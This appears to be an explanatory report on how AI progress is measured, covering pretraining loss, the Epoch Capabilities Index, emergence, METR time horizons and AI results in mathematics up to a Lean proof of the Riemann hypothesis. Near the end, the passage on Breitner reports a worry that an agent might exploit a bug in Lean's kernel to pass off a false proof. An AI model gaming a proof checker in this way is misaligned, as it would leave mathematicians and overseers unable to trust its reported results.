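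OpenAI's figures also show a sharp acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the research nonprofit METR, finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are nearly level on the chart despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

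Anthropic's figures provide some independent evidence, because they come from another company's models and a different text. The average penalty on that text fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November 2026 had a penalty of 0.225, which implies roughly double the earlier rate, although including an unreleased model exaggerates the change somewhat. The acceleration is probably real, but OpenAI's factor of seven may not apply to other companies.

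### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Perplexity can't measure how well finished models work, and no single test stays useful long enough to do so. To address this, Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025, which combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale and requires at least four scores for each model.

The method, called item response theory, comes from school exams, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability, C. Each test gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which reflects how sharply scores rise as models improve. A logistic curve then predicts the model's score on the test:

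score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

Two hypothetical tests illustrate how this deals with saturation. The easy one has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 150, and both have a steepness of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
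|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |

Between 140 and 150, the score on the hard test rises by 38 points, while the score on the easy test rises by only 10. Someone who looked only at the easy test would think that progress had slowed. Nobody needs to give the weakest model the hard test, or the strongest model the easy one, as long as enough models in between have taken both.

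Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. It puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The estimates have sizable margins of error. The 90% interval for Fable 5 is 159 to 166, so its lead of less than one point over GPT-5.5 Pro is not meaningful.

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that the values from before 2023 are very uncertain. For scale, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 12 points. In a separate Epoch AI analysis by model type, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, against 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the faster pace began around the time companies turned to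 reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

Any claim that progress has become faster depends on the index's scale. A test can show that one model is better than another, but there is no natural unit for how much better. The equal steps on the index rest on the assumption that scores follow logistic curves. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but change the measured rate of progress. The index also depends on its tests, so if developers train mainly for the skills that benchmarks cover, it will rise faster than models' general usefulness.

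Measures of progress in 2026 disagree. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found progress on that version was almost twice as fast as before. The public index shows no such acceleration, even though the trend in OpenAI's log-perplexity changes sharply. The two versions' scales also differ at the top, where Claude Fable 5 scores 162 on the public index and 170 on Anthropic's.

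Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis about the gap between perplexity and the public index. METR suggests that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. This skill raises scores on the tests in the index, but perplexity doesn't measure it.

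### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The average score across many tests can rise smoothly even when scores on particular tasks jump. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. On MMLU, for example, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored little better than chance, while some with 70 billion or more scored far above it. If dangerous abilities appear as abruptly, tests on today's models may not be enough to predict them.

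Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task takes ten steps and an answer counts as correct only if all of it matches. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
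| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a task with ten steps that must all be correct, a model whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80% still fails at least 89% of the time, and a small test might record a score of zero. When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the score rises from 35% to 90%, even though the model has not changed suddenly.

The Stanford researchers tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit according to how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps turned into steady improvement. Testing on more questions also showed that the smaller models' accuracy had been slightly above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

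Their argument explains many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter because some real tasks need every step to be right. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Someone who needs a ten-step job done without supervision gets little from a model that succeeds 35% of the time and a great deal from one that succeeds 90% of the time. For that person, exact match is the relevant score, and partial credit would be misleading. The gain in per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% can also be called large, since it cuts the error rate to a tenth of what it was.

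Real steps are not independent, either. A reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake, so it may finish a long task despite frequent errors. An early mistake that it doesn't correct can make all the later steps wrong. The formula shows how a jump can arise, but we can't use it to predict where one will occur on a particular task.

Some jumps remain when the scoring changes, which is a further difficulty for the Stanford view. In 2024, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained models of several sizes and tracked their performance against their pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. On MMLU and some other tests, models of all sizes scored near chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved. The pattern held even when the researchers used a measure that gives credit for assigning a higher probability to the right answer.

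The practical dispute is therefore about prediction, because even if some underlying quantity improves smoothly, developers need to know beforehand which abilities will appear at which level. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's perplexity chart. Pachocki's list of levels came only after the models existed. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70 but, as 杨 reports, cannot say what they will be, and researchers do not yet have tests for them.

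## The length of task that models can complete

Epoch AI's index ranks models in points that have no meaning outside the index. METR, a research nonprofit, uses a more familiar measure, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. On METR's tasks, the horizon of the best model rose from about two seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in April 2026.

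### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to about 30 hours.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
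| Fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that lacked usable times.

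Only successful human attempts count towards a task's length. On the tasks that take a minute or more, 286 of 558 attempts reached the required standard.

Each model then works on the tasks as an agent, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. METR repeats each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. When a result is a matter of degree, such as how fast the finished code runs, the pass mark represents what a skilled person achieved.

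Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. To summarize this, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same formula as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the logistic function. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely.

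Suppose a model makes 50 attempts each at 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and passes 41, 23 and 11 of them respectively. The best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 1.

| Task length | Actual success | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 82% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 20% |

The 50% time horizon is therefore one hour. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For the real models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

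A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limitations, a model that gets better at hard tasks may get a lower 80% horizon. If the hypothetical model passed 20 of its four-hour attempts instead of 11, and did as well as before on the rest, the best-fitting curve would be flatter. The 50% horizon would rise from 60 to 91 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall from 15 to 11 minutes.

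### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, so it could manage only tasks like choosing the right file name. METR gives these estimates for later models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
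| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update that enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a slightly shorter horizon for o3, about 110 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In March 2026, between the January update and Cotra's publication, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth, so the table somewhat understates the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

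In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is 28,800 times GPT-2's two seconds, so the horizon doubled nearly 15 times in the 86 months between the two models, or once every 5.8 months. Both estimates are rough, but an error of a factor of two in one of them would add or remove only one doubling, which would put the doubling time between 5.4 and 6.2 months.

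Growth was faster in the second half of this period. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in 49 months, or about once every seven months. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, it doubled about eight times in 37 months, or about once every four and a half months.

METR's own estimates of the doubling time, which use many models instead of two endpoints, have also fallen. In March 2025 METR put it at about seven months. A later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which includes o3, gives 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR reported 131 days, which is lower partly because the estimate starts in 2023. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period and 165 days from 2023. The new tasks shortened the estimate from 2023 to 131 days but hardly changed the one for the whole period, which was 197 days. For METR's November 2026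 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), the researchers added tasks that they expected to take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

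A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from public software projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume a programmer who knows the project well, are too short for the easier fixes. That would make older models look less capable than they were and growth look faster than it was.

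The researchers also read records of failed attempts to find out what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed. A longer horizon partly reflects a better ability to recover from mistakes, which a test of single questions would not measure.

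### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it added a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

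The strongest models were also passing most of the long tasks. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and the suite had few longer ones for Opus 4.6. Shorter tasks therefore determined most of the curve's shape.

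This meant that a model's 50% horizon could fall when it passed more short tasks. In a technical note of March 2026, METR changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because the fitting method penalizes surprising failures heavily. If the curve gave a failure a probability of 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9, calculated the same way as in language model training. At 10%, the penalty would be only 2.3. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks, and the suite had no 40-hour or 100-hour tasks to test this prediction. Removing the failures on trivial tasks made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

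A few tasks could also change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few research engineering problems that Opus 4.6 solved and Opus 4.5 often did not. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized those problems. Opus 4.6 may be very good at the kind of optimization they require.

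The times for the longest tasks are probably too high as well. METR found that estimates of task length are typically within a factor of four of the true length, so some tasks look long only because someone overestimated their length. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. A more ambitious correction for errors in the times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR has little confidence in it because it relies on adding artificial errors and extrapolating backwards. These corrections leave the horizon within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

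Newer models made the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. The longer tasks in November were a response to this.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 16-hour horizon means that a model can complete tasks that would take a person about 16 hours, not that it can run on its own for that long. The person's time indicates how hard the task is. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 worked for days on an engineering project gives the model's running time, and a person could need more or less time for the same work.

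METR does not count a long list of small jobs as a long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. In its typical long task, each step depends on the last, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each fix reveals another fault.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

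Employers also can't use the horizon to work out what share of a job a model could do. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, so the times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. To check how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced colleague between half an hour and an hour and a half. The sample was small, but it suggests that a model's horizon is much shorter when measured by the times of people who already know the system well.

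Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

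### Two reanalyses of METR's data

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by allowing that amount to vary. They used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for models, then compared these estimates with how long the tasks took people.

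The difficulty of a task for models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which bends to fit this flat stretch, predicted results it had not been fitted to better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. The gain came largely from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

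GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so models crossed this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, and some of the apparent acceleration in those years may have been easy progress. That can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon kept growing quickly beyond the flat stretch, where human time is a good guide to difficulty. It was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five times that for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every four months.

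Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result suggests caution about longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If it flattened out again between, say, 50 and 500 hours, models would seem to improve much faster once they reached that range, and if it rose more steeply, they would seem to stall.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) questions the human times instead. METR's calculation treats each time as exact, even when it is based on one or two attempts or on an estimate. When the post accounts for this uncertainty, the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

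The horizons themselves are much less certain. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon could be too low or too high by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts indicate.

Both findings can be true because the doubling time depends only on ratios. Dividing o3's 121 minutes and Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by 2.3 gives 53 and 139 minutes, and the second is still about 2.6 times the first. Kwa and colleagues had already said they trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, for a similar reason. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon.

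An error in the recorded task times that grew with the length of the task would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional would. In that case, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, and horizons would have grown faster than METR estimates.

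*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the same data. They match past growth almost equally well but give very different forecasts, so predictions based on the trend depend heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses.

### Tasks that require judgment

Almost all the evidence so far comes from tasks that a program can score, which is the kind reasoning models are trained on most. Choosing a new research direction is different, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

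In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this gap by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, so they were only slightly closer to ordinary work.

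In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on conceptual reasoning and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that judgment to tasks with verifiable results.

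The November report included two tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

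METR specializes in designing tests of AI, so its staff are well qualified to judge the models' designs and probably hard to please. Many capable programmers might also fail to produce a design that METR's staff would use. The staff judged each design only as "useful" or "not useful", so models' designs could improve a great deal without any of them passing. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because people did better on the same task. However, philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good, so a model's score also depends on whose judgments METR treated as correct.

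## Mathematics, from school word problems to open problems

Mathematical answers are much easier to check than research designs or philosophical arguments, and researchers have tested AI on mathematics throughout the decade. Around 2015, the best programs failed problems that many 12-year-olds can solve. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

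### School problems and long addition

In *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014) described a program that learned from 514 problems on a tutoring website. A typical problem was to find how many children visited an amusement park, given the prices of children's and adults' tickets, the total number of visitors and the total revenue. The 514 problems reduced to 28 systems of equations, which the program stored as templates with gaps. Given a new problem, it chose a template, filled the gaps with numbers and nouns from the text, and solved the equations. It answered almost 70% of new problems correctly.

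In one problem, the program failed to find the width of a 25-inch-tall print of a painting 10 inches tall and 15 inches wide. The answer is 37.5 inches, because a print keeps the proportions of the original. That fact wasn't stated in the problem, and the program had learned nothing about prints.

Later language models learned such facts from ordinary text, but they were poor at calculating. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that in 2020 OpenAI showed GPT-3 a few solved arithmetic problems, then tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind.

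| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | 9% | 10% |

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit additions used to test it and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model had learned part of the usual method.

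Carrying is hard for a model that has to write the answer immediately, starting with the first digit. For example, 4,567 + 2,438 is 7,005, but 4,561 + 2,438 is 6,999. Changing the 7 in the first number to a 1 changes the first digit of the answer because it removes a chain of three carries. GPT-3 had no space to work through such a chain before writing the first digit.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The language models they tested scored between 3% and 7%. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

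### Written-out steps and rewards for right answers

The first big improvement came from getting models to write out intermediate steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model eight example problems before each new one. PaLM solved 18% of the school problems in GSM8K when the examples contained only answers, and 57% when they also contained the working. Its parameters were the same in both cases. Each step the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can do a long calculation as a series of short ones.

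Later in 2022, Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 50% on MATH when Google had it write many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

Minerva learned from working that people had written. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own working as well, as long as a program can tell whether the final answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to one problem, and four reach the right answer. A right solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The method then gives each solution a score:

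A = (reward − average) / standard deviation.

The right solutions score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

With this training, one DeepSeek model improved from 16% to 71% on a 2024 American competition whose answers are all whole numbers. The training included no examples of good working, and the model's solutions grew much longer as it progressed. OpenAI's o1 had already saturated MATH in September 2024, three and a half years after the benchmark's release, scoring about 95% compared with 60% for GPT-4o.

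A solution can earn the reward by reaching the right number, even if its reasoning is bad. Most research mathematics has no final number. Mathematicians want a proof, and every step has to be right.

### Lean and the Olympiad

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as m + m and n + n, gives m + n as half of their sum, and shows that (m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n). If any part is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

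Writing formal proofs used to take people a long time. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked volunteers to check a difficult proof that he himself was not entirely sure about. Johan Commelin, who led the work, feared that it would take a year or more and that other mathematicians would be indifferent to the result, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). The volunteers confirmed the crucial part in about six months.

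Lean lets AI developers reward a model for a whole proof instead of just a final answer. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean and learned from the ones the kernel accepted. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. They solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some proofs took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

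A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, though both failed the sixth problem. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its model's. The timeline on Lean's website also lists a gold that year for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, both of which used Lean.

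Olympiad problems require ingenuity but no mathematics beyond school level. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, has hundreds of unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Many would take a specialist hours or days, and each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. At first no model solved even 2% of them. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

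OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, although it had agreed not to train on them. Open problems avoid that worry because they have no known answers that could have been in a model's training data.

### Open problems in 2026

The first fairly famous open problem solved by a language model was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for a flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI published hundreds more results on 6 October.

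The day before that release, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two basic assumptions of computer science in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method checks, for every pair, whether the list contains the number that would cancel their sum, which takes about n² steps. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2, but the new one reduces it to 1.9992. The paper also reduces the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

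These improvements have no practical use. Considering only the exponent, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. It would save half the steps only if the list's length were a 377-digit number. The result matters because computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution, and those arguments no longer hold.

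An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in the field, then worked through it, simplifying and strengthening the argument.

On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces match continuously if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing, and they match smoothly if this can be done without creases. In 1956, John Milnor found seven-dimensional spaces that match the seven-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The conjecture was that no such spaces exist in four dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed some, and the main result has a proof in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). It is unclear how much OpenAI's researchers guided the model. Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 concerned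 a different question, about three-dimensional spaces.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying how prime numbers are distributed. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Some zeros are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2.

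The positions of the zeros determine how accurately we can estimate the number of primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula gives about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes below x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for any x above 2,657. This limit is about 550 when x is a million. Hundreds of papers derive other results from the hypothesis.

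On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general form of it, made with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's accompanying note, which describes how the two divided the work. According to the note, Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Alpöge writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", for example by suggesting the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

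Human guidance may have mattered more here than in other recent results. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is less certain how to divide the credit between Alpöge's skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power.

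The proof itself is in much less doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after a day of work, based on four checks. First, experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Second, dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, so a changed definition had not made the problem easier. Fourth, several independent checkers accepted the proof, in case Lean's kernel had a bug.

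These checks were surprisingly quick for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but many other people compiled the code and obtained an identical exported proof.

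Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the kernel, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing an honest proof. He had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He had nevertheless just built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

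The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from the same day by how well people understand them and puts this one last. He expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it.

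A proof in ordinary prose can be easier to follow and still be wrong. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### The invariant subspace problem

Anthropic's proof about invariant subspaces, released on 2 December, is only five pages long, and the question takes just a little algebra to explain.

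A linear operator is a rule that moves vectors and preserves addition and scaling. For example, one operator on the plane turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y). It moves most vectors off their original lines, but every vector on the horizontal axis stays on that axis. The axis is therefore an invariant subspace, which means the operator sends every vector in it to a vector that is also in it.

A quarter turn of the plane, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), has an invariant line only if the coordinates can be complex numbers. It sends the vector (1, i) to (−i, 1), which is −i times (1, i), so the multiples of (1, i) form an invariant line. In any finite number of dimensions, finding an invariant line comes down to solving a polynomial equation, which always has a complex solution.

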